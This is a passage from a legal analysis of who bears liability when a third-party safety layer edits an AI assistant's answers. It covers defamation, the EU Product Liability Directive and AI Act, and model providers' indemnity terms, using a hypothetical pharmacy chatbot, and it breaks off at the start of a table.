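| The layer deletes "not" | The regulator found that Hale did not falsify prescriptions. | The regulator found that Hale did falsify prescriptions. |
| The layer removes a qualifier | Hale falsified prescriptions, according to a complaint that the regulator rejected. | Hale falsified prescriptions. |
| The layer inserts a false correction | Hale is licensed to practise. | Hale is suspended. |

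In the first version, the model wrote something true, so Hale has no obvious claim against its provider. The layer created the accusation and the pharmacy displayed it, so both the layer's vendor and the pharmacy could be liable.

The second version is riskier for the model provider. A person who repeats an accusation is generally as responsible for it as the person who first made it, even if they add "according to a complaint". The provider could reply that its full sentence tells readers that the regulator rejected the complaint. Many states also protect fair reports of official proceedings, but the report is no longer fair once the layer removes the outcome.

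The false correction might come from a file that the developer uploaded while Hale was suspended and never updated. In that case, the layer worked as designed, as in the SuperWidget example. Apart from the claim against the pharmacy, Hale's best claim may be against the developer. The vendor would share the risk if its layer presented an old document as current.

Hale also has to prove publication, meaning the defendant deliberately or carelessly communicated the statement to someone else. The pharmacy did so on its own website, and it would be unwise to blame the chatbot after *Moffatt*. The vendor might argue that it only returned text to another company's software. That defence is weak if the vendor knew customers would read the text, because the author of a defamatory statement is usually liable for repetition they could expect.

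### Whose fault counts?

Private individuals who sue over a matter of public concern must prove at least negligence. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Judge Adams explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) that when the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind.

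This requirement is hard to meet when software writes the sentence, because perhaps nobody at any of the companies read it before the customer did. An engineer at the vendor may know that the layer sometimes drops words without knowing that a sentence about Hale is false. In *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), a case about a journalist accused of altering quotations, the Supreme Court held that even a deliberate alteration does not show knowledge of falsity unless it materially changes the meaning. Deleting "not" does change the meaning, but the vendor did not choose to delete it.

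Negligence is easier to investigate. Hale could ask whether the vendor had ever tested its layer on sentences with negations and counted how many had their meaning reversed. Such a test is cheap, and a vendor that rewrites statements about people without running one would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

A complaint can show that one company knew about an error without showing that another did. If Hale writes to the pharmacy and the same answer appears a week later, the pharmacy knew about the error, but the vendor did not unless the pharmacy passed the complaint on. The evidence of fault may then be weakest against the vendor, even though only the vendor can repair the layer.

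### The lawsuits so far

*Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) surveys disputes involving OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and others over false AI statements. The best-known decision is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), from a Georgia trial court. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, but the journalist didn't believe it. OpenAI won without a trial, on several independent grounds. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. According to the Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*, the court also found neither negligence nor actual malice, given OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters had conceded that he was not harmed.

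Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers the case important partly because of what it left unresolved. The facts in *Walters* were unusually favorable to OpenAI. By contrast, someone who reads on a pharmacy's website that Hale falsified prescriptions may have no reason to doubt it.

In July 2026 a Delaware court let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit against Google. Starbuck complains of 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault. He says he had sent Google's legal department two letters before the first statement appeared. The judge, Adams, distinguished the Georgia case *Walters* because the court there had ruled after seeing the evidence, including what warnings the journalist had received. In Delaware, a claim survives at this stage if success is merely possible.

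That low standard explains why the judge did not reject some weak allegations. Starbuck relies on Google's own AI for the claims that it told 2,843,917 users falsehoods about him and that Google deliberately engineered it to harm people like him. A chatbot may have no access to such information, and these statements could be as invented as the accusations. The letters are much stronger evidence if they identified the false statements and reached someone who could act on them.

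In its motion, Google argued only about publication, malice and damages, and did not ask the court to dismiss the case under Section 230. It assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck dropped a similar suit he had earlier brought against Meta, according to Claims Journal (2026).

The other major suit against Google comes from Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to lost business, because customers cancelled contracts. It wants more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

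The German ruling on Google's search summaries, mentioned earlier, went further than any of these. On 28 May 2026 the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop associating two publishing companies with subscription scams, after the AI had confused them with other businesses. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and none of the linked websites made the connection. It added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue for the false claim. Such an order does not require fault, but it does not award damages.

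The court's reasoning would help a model provider whose true draft was made false by the layer, because that provider resembles the websites in the Munich case. It would not help the pharmacy, which chose to offer the assistant to the public. It is less clear how the court would have treated the layer vendor, because the judges relied on Google being the only company that could influence the algorithms, whereas several companies influence the pharmacy's answers.

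### An edited answer under someone else's name

Suppose the pharmacy states in its chat window that a well-known provider's model wrote the answers. After the safety layer rewrites an answer, that statement is no longer quite true. The provider may be blamed for words its model never produced, and customers may trust the layer's words because of the provider's name.

Monty Python, the British comedy group, made a similar complaint in *Gilliam v. ABC* (1976). The American network ABC had acquired the right to broadcast programmes the group had written for the BBC. It combined three of them into a 90-minute special and cut 24 minutes to make room for advertisements and remove material it considered offensive. The cuts removed the climax of some sketches. A federal appeal court ordered a preliminary injunction against further broadcasts. The court thought the group would probably win its copyright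 claim, because the cuts went beyond what the licence allowed. It also accepted a claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, because ABC had presented a mutilated work as the group's own.

A model provider could not easily use the copyright part of the decision, because American copyright law requires a human author. The Lanham Act is more promising, but in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) the Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods under the Act means whoever produced the physical goods, not the author of the ideas in them. The provider would therefore do better to argue that its name falsely suggests it approved the edited answer.

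The same problem arises when an answer cites a source. If the layer changes a dose but leaves "according to the NHS" in place, it attributes a false figure to the NHS. Quinn Emanuel notes that The New York Times and other publishers have brought trademark claims over AI-written text that carried their names.

The judges in *Gilliam* disagreed about whether a label would resolve the Lanham Act claim. Judge Gurfein thought the claim would disappear if ABC made clear that the group had not approved the edited version. The majority doubted that a few words at the start would be enough, since viewers might tune in late and could not compare the broadcast with the original. A pharmacy customer cannot see the model's draft either, and a screenshot may cut off the label.

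A label such as "edited by a safety filter from another company" would correct the attribution and might send complaints to the right place. It would not help Hale, because the accusation would remain. It also would not tell the customer in case A that the advice was incomplete. A more useful label for that customer would state that the filter had removed part of the answer about safe doses, and that people with a medical condition should ask a pharmacist before taking the tablets.

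## How does EU law divide liability after a modification?

The EU wrote its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), with software in mind, while American courts have to fit safety layers into rules made for presses, forklifts and encyclopedias. The directive governs who must compensate an injured person. A separate regulation, the AI Act, governs which company must test, document and monitor an AI system. A company can comply with the AI Act and still owe compensation under the directive.

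### Where and when the directive applies

The directive replaces one from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products from after 9 December. Since the old directive covers only products from before 9 December, neither would have applied to a product launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

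Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that older products stay under the old rules, and that lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software. A model launched in 2025 may still come under the new directive if its maker changes it substantially through an update, because the changed version counts as newly supplied on the date of the change.

Each member state must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Twelve others had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October. In Austria, Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

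If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, an injured customer generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. The courts must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the customer may have a claim against the state. To avoid this complication, suppose the pharmacy chain operates in Germany and launches its assistant in January 2027.

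### Software is a product, but information is not

American courts still argue about whether software is a product, but in the EU it is one under Article 4(1). This applies whether the software runs on the user's device or on a distant server, so the model, the safety layer and the finished assistant can each be a product. However, EU lawmakers added in recital 13, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product.

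The pharmacy's customer was hurt by following text, so every defendant is likely to cite that recital. They could also cite *VI v KRONE* (2021), in which an Austrian newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of a few minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

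The customer has a good counterargument, because nobody wrote the advice in advance and the software composed it while running. Recital 13 refers to damage that software causes "through its execution", and under recital 32 a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The defence would be stronger if the assistant had displayed a leaflet word for word. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide when software errors justify a claim. The rest of this analysis assumes that a harmful answer can make the software defective.

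### Who counts as a manufacturer?

The application developer is a manufacturer because it made the assistant. The pharmacy may be one too, because Article 4(10) also covers a business that has a product designed or made for it, and one that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. A pharmacy that ordered a custom assistant and gave it the chain's name probably meets both descriptions. Careful testing would then be no defence, since liability under the directive is strict. A pharmacy that used a standard assistant under the developer's name could more easily argue that it was only a user.

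The model provider and the layer vendor make components. Under Article 8(1), the manufacturer of a defective component is liable if the component makes the finished product defective and became part of that product within the control of the product's manufacturer. The developer, as manufacturer of the finished product, is also liable. The customer can therefore sue the developer without finding out whether the model or the layer was defective.

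If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue its importer or its authorised representative, a person in the EU with a written mandate to carry out certain tasks for it. The AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint such a representative, so a firm that took on the role to handle paperwork could face an injury claim.

### Was the layer inside the manufacturer's control?

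Under Article 4(5), a component is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer adds it, or authorises or consents to someone else adding it. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid an addition. A model provider therefore does not bring safety layers within its control just by listing them as compatible on its website.

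A manufacturer that presents another company's component as part of its own product, however, can be liable for defects in that component. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television presented as including a video application, which the buyer has to download from another firm. The television's manufacturer remains liable for defects in the application, alongside the firm that made it. A provider that advertised "a medical model with a dosage filter" would be in a similar position, even if another company supplied the filter.

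The table shows how the arrangement changes the list of possible defendants when the defect is in the layer.

| How the layer was added | Whose control was it in? | Whom the customer can sue |
|---|---|---|
| The developer built it into the assistant before launch | The developer's | Developer, layer vendor, and the pharmacy if it counts as a manufacturer |
| The provider sold model and layer as one product, which the developer built in | The provider's and the developer's | The same companies and the model provider |
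| The pharmacy bought a standard assistant and added the layer without the developer's consent | Neither the provider's nor the developer's | Layer vendor, and the pharmacy if the change was substantial |

The vendor appears in every row of the table. If its layer was added outside the control of the assistant's manufacturer, the vendor is no longer liable as the maker of a component. But its software is a product in its own right, and recital 36 confirms that the customer can sue the vendor as the maker of that product.

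The developer's position changes most. When the pharmacy adds the layer, the developer can escape liability under Article 11(1)(c) by proving that the defect probably did not exist at launch. The developer loses this defence under Article 11(2) if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control.

Article 4(5) also treats a manufacturer as having control if it can still supply updates, as most developers of online assistants can. The better reading is that this control extends to the software the developer can update, which does not include the pharmacy's filter. The customer might argue that it covers the filter too, but then the developer would be responsible for almost anything a customer attached to its product, and the limits in recital 18 would have little effect. If the developer noticed the filter and released an update to make it work better,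 though, a court could easily find consent.

### When is a modification substantial?

Under Article 8(2), a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer of the modified product. Article 4(18) refers first to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial". If that law sets no threshold, the change has to meet two conditions:

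- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk.

Under Recital 39's looser wording, a change in the risk alone would seem to be enough. The article, which is the binding text, requires both conditions.

An external layer leaves the model unchanged, but it can modify the assistant by changing its answers. Suppose the pharmacy adds an overdose rule that removes the lower maximum dose for people with liver disease. The dangerous gap this leaves in the assistant's advice is a new hazard. Showing that the rule reduced the total number of wrong answers would not help the pharmacy, because either a new hazard or a higher risk is enough.

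The foresight condition is harder to apply. If the developer's risk assessment included the sentence "customers may connect their own filters", the pharmacy could argue that the developer had foreseen the change. The developer would reply that it had foreseen filters, but not one that deleted dose limits. If the pharmacy won this argument, it would not become a manufacturer by adding the layer. The developer might still prove that the defect arose later and outside its control. If it did, the customer would have a product claim only against the layer vendor, and would have to prove negligence to claim against the pharmacy.

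Under Article 11(1)(g), a company that becomes a manufacturer by modifying a product is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. In case B, where the pharmacy's added layer let through a wrong dose from the model, the pharmacy could use the stored draft to prove that the error came from the model. The defence would fail in case A, where the layer deleted the limit. It should also fail in case D, because the advice became misleading only when the pharmacy combined the layer with the model.

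### The five cases

When the developer combines the model and the layer before launch, as is usual, the developer can be liable in all five cases. The pharmacy can be too, if it counts as a manufacturer. The component makers' liability varies from case to case.

| Case | Model provider | Layer vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A. The layer misreads a correct draft | Not liable, because the model's answer was sound | Liable, unless the developer's design caused the deletion |
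| B. A wrong draft passes unchanged | Liable if the error shows that the model is defective | May be liable if the layer was meant to stop wrong doses |
| C. The layer replaces a wrong dose with a new error | Probably not liable, because the customer never saw its figure | Liable for the false sentence |
| D. Model and layer are each sound, but the edited text misleads | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, unless it supplied the rule for use in pharmacies |
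| E. The layer was off | As in case B | Not liable, unless the layer had failed or appeared to be on |

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Among other circumstances, the court must consider any failure of a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage to fulfil that purpose (Article 7(2)(i)). European Union lawmakers had smoke alarms in mind. In case B, the customer can therefore complain that the layer failed to catch the wrong dose, without showing that it made matters worse. The vendor can still argue that nobody expects a filter to catch everything, which would be more convincing if its advertising had given an error rate.

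In case D, both component makers can rely on Article 11(1)(f), which exempts a component's manufacturer from liability if it proves that the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. Here, the developer chose to combine the model with the rule. The result is similar under the American component parts doctrine, but in the EU the customer does not have to prove that the developer was careless.

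The defence has a weakness, because Article 7(2)(d) directs courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the one in question. A general-purpose model works with thousands of filters, and its provider could hardly predict what each will delete. But a vendor that sells an overdose rule to pharmacies knows what kind of text the rule will process, so a court could find the rule itself defective.

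The provider is more exposed to liability after the June update, because the new version of the model moved the liver limit into a sentence that the layer deletes. The provider controls the update, so it cannot defend itself by pointing out that the model was safe at launch. The customer would still have to prove that the new version was defective, even though its answers were correct. Under Article 7(3), a version is not defective just because a better one exists.

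Suppose a pharmacy employee in case E switched the layer off. If the model was defective, its provider cannot use this to reduce what it owes the customer, because under Article 13(1) another party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. The customer's own fault can reduce it, so a defendant might argue that anyone with cirrhosis should have read the leaflet in the packet of tablets.

### Evidence and presumptions

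Under Article 9, a customer who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For the pharmacy assistant, this would include the draft answer, the layer's result and the settings. The court must protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate, but it can require a company to present technical records in an understandable form. Reed Smith calls this a considerable change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

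The directive does not harmonise disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. If the customer sues only the pharmacy and the vendor holds the important log, access to that log depends on national law. This gives the customer a reason to sue every company in the chain.

Under Article 10, the court presumes that a defendant's product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. An assistant that recommends twelve tablets to any adult might meet the last condition. Once the customer has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if that kind of harm is typical of such a defect.

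Under Article 10(4), if the technology is so complex that the customer would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, they only have to show that the defect, or the causal link, is likely. Recital 48 names machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the customer does not have to explain how the system works.

Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. In case A, the model provider could do so by producing a copy of the correct draft. If nobody kept one, the presumption might remain, and a provider whose model had answered correctly could have to pay. But the disclosure rule covers only evidence that a defendant still has, so a developer that routinely deleted its chats after 30 days would not necessarily trigger a presumption, unless the law required it to keep them.

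### Sharing the bill

Under Article 12(1), companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. National law determines how the company that pays can recover the others' shares. No contract between the companies can limit what they owe the customer.

Article 12(2) lets a small software firm agree with the buyer of its component that the buyer will not pass such a loss back to the firm. The firm must have been a small enterprise when it first sold the component, which EU law defines as having fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million, counting linked companies. Suppose a layer vendor with twelve employees has such an agreement with the developer. If an injured customer collects €100,000 from the developer, the developer cannot recover any of it from the vendor.

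The protection is incomplete. The customer can still sue the vendor for the full amount, and the vendor would have to pay before trying to recover anything from the developer. The pharmacy did not sign the waiver, so it might also seek a share from the vendor. In a survey updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) found that the German and Slovak drafts left out Article 12(2). The German government considered it unnecessary because companies can already agree on such a waiver under ordinary contract law.

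### Which losses are covered?

Only natural persons can claim, and Article 6 lists the kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

The customer with liver damage can recover medical costs and lost earnings. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The €500 deductible for property damage no longer applies.

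The directive does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. An airline passenger who lost a refund because of a chatbot's mistake would need another legal basis, such as national contract law. So would Ellen Hale, the pharmacist whose reputation suffered because a layer deleted the word "not". She could perhaps bring a product claim if the accusation caused a recognised psychiatric illness, but she would have to persuade the court that a false sentence about her was a safety defect.

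The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act does not provide for compensation, but if the pharmacy assistant violates one of the Act's safety requirements, the customer may benefit from the directive's presumption of a defect. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their providers to keep those logs for at least six months. Recital 46 of the directive mentions products that lack a legally required logging function.

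The Act distinguishes between a model and a system. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components, such as a user interface. The company that trained the pharmacy's model is the provider of a general-purpose model. The developer is the provider of the assistant as a system, unless the pharmacy had the assistant made and offers it under its own name. In that case the pharmacy is both its provider and its deployer.

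Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. An assistant that explains the packet leaflet is probably not high-risk. One that recommends doses for individual patients might be a medical device. If it is, and the law requires an outside body to assess it, the AI Act treats it as high-risk.

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

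- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A pharmacy that bought a shopping assistant and had it recommend doses to patients could become the provider of a high-risk system. Adding a safety layer to an existing medical assistant could have the same effect. The AI Act treats a change as substantial if it alters the purpose the original provider assessed, or if the provider's assessment did not foresee the change and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. The same test probably applies to high-risk systems under the Product Liability Directive, because that directive refers to product safety law before using its own definition.

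The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This transfer covers only duties under the AI Act, so the original company can still be liable to an injured customer for a defect that existed before the change.

A layer vendor usually supplies its module before the assistant goes on the market, so it has not modified an existing system. In that case, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the pharmacy assistant, the agreement should state that the layer reads each message separately, and give the developer enough access to test what the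 layer deletes. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

### Is the layer a safety component?

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function for a product or AI system, or whose failure endangers people or property. A filter that removes dangerous medical advice seems to fit both parts of the definition.

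The "safety component" label has few consequences in an ordinary chatbot. A safety component is high-risk only in certain settings, such as critical infrastructure or a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act. In a medical assistant that needs such an assessment, a layer that uses AI could be a high-risk system in its own right. If the layer is sold as part of the assistant under the assistant manufacturer's name, that manufacturer takes on the provider's duties. A simple word filter would probably fall outside these rules because it may not be an AI system.

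The high-risk rules have also been delayed. They were due to apply from August 2026 to uses the Act lists directly, and from August 2027 to products such as medical devices. According to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has revised the Act's timelines. The Commission had proposed final dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

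### The one-third guideline

A company that changes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines from July 2025, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The suggested indicator is whether the change took more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. A company above that threshold has to document its modification, but not the model's whole history.

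If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

An external safety layer seems to fall outside this guideline, which measures the computing power used to change a model. The layer leaves the model as it is and changes only its answers after the model produces them. In the AI Act's terms, the layer is a further component of the system.

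If the vendor built its rewriter by further training an existing open model, the guideline does apply, but to the vendor's modification of that open model. The vendor would have to compare the compute it used for its own training with the compute used to train the original model. For a small rewriter like the ones Ji and colleagues built, the ratio would be far below one third.

A layer that rewrites every medical answer may affect users more than a large amount of extra training would, yet its vendor has no duties as a provider of the underlying model. The guideline is easier to apply than a test of effects, because a company can count its calculations but would struggle to measure a change in generality. However, a small amount of training can remove much of a model's protection against misuse. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a change below it as significant.

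### Do adapters inside the model change the answer?

An adapter is closer to a modification in the ordinary sense, because it adds trained numbers to the model's own calculations. Under the one-third guideline, this hardly matters. Take an invented model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for every token:

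6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³

The threshold is one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. By the same rule, training an adapter for the model on 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold. A vendor could train all six of IBM's correction adapters, and thousands more, without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model.

The Product Liability Directive has no such threshold. The Commission's guideline is not binding, and it covers who has duties as a model provider, not who is liable for injuries. A court deciding an injury claim would more likely ask whether the adapter changed the model's performance in an unforeseen way and created a new hazard. Even a tiny adapter could meet that test if it removed dose limits, and whoever installed it and supplied the changed model would then be liable as the changed model's manufacturer.

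That company may find it easier to prove its defence than one that had retrained the whole model, because with IBM's adapters the original model still writes the draft by itself. If a stored draft already contained the wrong dose, the company could argue that the defect lay in a part its adapter did not affect. Ordinary retraining can change every weight, so it would be very hard to separate the original model's defects from those the retraining introduced.

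Control depends on where the adapter runs. If the model provider trains and hosts it as a service for the developer, the provider has at least authorised the modification, so it could not defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the model's launch. If a vendor downloads a model's published weights and adds the adapter on its own servers, the original provider has a much better argument that the change was outside its control.

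The customer could reply that the provider's licence expressly allows modification, and that Article 4(5) covers a manufacturer that "authorises" one. Read literally, this would make any company that commercially publishes its weights responsible for changes by people it has never heard of. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making an addition technically possible, which suggests a narrower reading. But a licence gives explicit permission, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether general permission to modify a model is enough. The directive excludes weights released under a free and open-source licence outside any commercial activity.

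## How do contracts and insurance shift the loss between the companies?

Liability law determines which companies an injured customer can sue, but those companies split the loss largely according to contracts they signed beforehand. Many of these contracts contain an indemnity, in which one company promises to cover another's losses from claims. Most also contain a cap, which limits what one company can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous twelve months.

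### What a contract cannot do

The pharmacy's customer did not sign the contract between the developer and the model provider, so a liability cap in it doesn't reduce the customer's claim. The pharmacy could put a disclaimer in its own terms of use, which the customer accepts, but American courts generally do not let the seller of a new product use a disclaimer to defeat a personal injury claim. In the UK, a business cannot exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and the EU's new directive forbids companies to use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person.

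Companies can still agree on who ultimately bears the cost. In the English case *Thompson v. T. Lohan* (1987), a firm hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. The victim's widow won damages from the firm. The hire contract made the firm's customer responsible for the driver's mistakes, and the Court of Appeal let the firm recover the money from that customer. The British ban on excluding liability for death did not apply, because the contract did not limit the widow's claim.

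### What the published terms cover

The large model providers promise to defend their business customers against some claims over a model's answers, but only claims about intellectual property (IP), such as a publisher's complaint that an answer copied its book. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment all limit the promise in this way. Google Cloud has one indemnity for its training data and another for its models' output, and describes both as covering IP claims. None of these promises would help a pharmacy sued over a customer's liver damage or sued by Ellen Hale for defamation.

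Microsoft and Google Cloud also sell safety layers, on less generous terms. Microsoft supplies previews, including its correction feature, "as is" and "with all faults". Google Cloud gives no indemnity for preview products and limits its liability for them to $25,000, or to the contract's ordinary cap if that is lower. Any exception in the main contract for death or injury caused by negligence still applies. An undated version of Google Cloud's list of services covered by the output indemnity includes Gemini but not Model Armor, its safety layer.

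| Supplier and product | Date of the terms | Indemnity for the customer | Does it lapse if the output is changed or combined? | Must filters stay on? | Cap on the supplier's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, models | 13 November 2026; main agreement 1 January 2026 | IP claims | Yes | Yes, OpenAI's own | Twelve months' payments, except for the indemnity |
| Anthropic, models | 17 June 2025 | IP claims | Only to the extent that the claim arises from the change or combination | The indemnity clause has no such condition | Twelve months' fees, except for the indemnity |
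| Google, Gemini | Indemnity wording undated | IP claims | The output clause has no such exclusion | Yes | Set in the main agreement |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Includes changes of 15 June 2026 | IP claims | Only if the customer knew, or should have known, that the change was likely to infringe | Yes, with further measures | Set in the main agreement |
| Microsoft, correction layer | As above | The preview clause mentions none | Not addressed | Not addressed | Set in the main agreement |
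| Google Cloud, Model Armor | Later than 18 February 2026; list undated | Not on the list for the output indemnity | Not applicable | Not applicable | Set in the main agreement; at most $25,000 for preview features |

The dates for OpenAI's current main agreement (1 January 2026) and Anthropic's terms come from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks online terms. ConductAtlas also reports that the OpenAI agreement keeps the twelve-month cap. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) covers changes through 15 November and lists none to the copyright or high-risk clauses after June. The Google wording comes from Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, and Google's main agreement may add exclusions.

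### Can a safety layer cancel the indemnity?

Suppose the model's draft copies two paragraphs from a drug handbook. The safety layer removes a customer's name from the answer but leaves the copied text in, and the handbook's publisher sues the developer.

Under OpenAI's terms, the developer loses its indemnity if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" OpenAI's relevant filtering or safety features, or if the output was "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" other companies' products. Even if the developer kept all of OpenAI's filters on, OpenAI could refuse to cover the claim because another company's layer modified the answer. It could refuse even though the change, which removed a name, had nothing to do with the copying.

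The two conditions can conflict even without an outside layer. If one of OpenAI's tools flags a passage, the developer must either ignore the tool by keeping the passage or modify the output by cutting it. The safest course would be to discard the whole answer. Read literally, the words about combination would also exclude almost every product built on the API, since any website that displays the answer comes from someone other than OpenAI. An arbitrator might reject that reading because it would leave API customers with almost no protection.

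Anthropic's wording avoids most of this problem. It also excludes modified and combined outputs, as did the early version described in JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, but only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the modification or combination. The copied paragraphs were already in the draft, so the indemnity should still apply.

Microsoft allows modification unless the customer knows, or should know, that the result is likely to infringe someone's rights. Removing a name would not trigger that exception. The developer must still prove that it took the precautions in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. It has to instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test the product for copied material and keep the test report. If the product generates open-ended text, the developer must also keep filters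 on for protected text and for attempts to trick the model. Microsoft does not cover text that a delayed filter flags as protected.

Google's published output clause also requires customers to use its filters and other tools, but it does not exclude modified output, so the conflict is clearest in OpenAI's terms. A developer with enough bargaining power could ask OpenAI for a term that keeps the indemnity in place after a safety layer edits an answer, unless the edit caused the infringement. That term would help with the handbook publisher's claim, but not with an injury claim.

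### When the developer has to pay for the provider

After an injury, the customer may instead have to indemnify the provider. Microsoft warns that it did not design its online services for any use in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. A customer that uses them this way must cover Microsoft's damages and legal costs from any resulting claim, without a cap, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. This clause probably applies to an assistant that gives paracetamol doses.

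The May 2025 version of OpenAI's main agreement is broader in one respect, because it applies whether or not the use is dangerous. OpenAI's customer must cover third-party claims "related to" its applications or content, and again the cap does not apply. If the pharmacy's customer sued OpenAI over the assistant, OpenAI could require the developer to cover the claim.

American courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. Microsoft's clause mentions negligence and strict liability, but OpenAI's mentions neither, so the developer could argue that it never agreed to pay for OpenAI's negligence. The developer would have more trouble arguing that OpenAI had promised reliable medical advice, because OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI's main agreement also leaves the customer to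 judge whether the output is accurate.

Anthropic requires its customers to cover fewer claims: those related to the data they or their users supply, or to uses that break its rules. It also requires them to warn users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. A developer that leaves out this warning breaks the contract, which could weaken its position in a dispute with Anthropic.

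In Google's terms for American government buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft, the customer's indemnity similarly covers the customer's own materials and breaches of the rules on use. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud explicitly barred customers from using AI agents for high-risk activities and extended the customer's indemnity to breaches involving agents. A chat assistant that orders medicines might count as an agent, but one that only answers questions may not.

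### A $1 million judgment

Suppose the customer in case B, where the model's wrong dose passed through the layer unchanged, sues only the pharmacy and wins $1 million in a state with joint and several liability. The pharmacy pays and seeks contribution from the other companies. A court assigns 30% of the responsibility each to the model provider and the developer, and 20% each to the layer vendor and the pharmacy.

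In this example, which uses invented figures, the pharmacy pays the developer $120,000 a year, and the developer pays the model provider $60,000 and the layer vendor $30,000. Each contract caps the supplier's liability at twelve months' fees. The table shows who bears the loss under different terms.

| Terms | Pharmacy | Developer | Layer vendor | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
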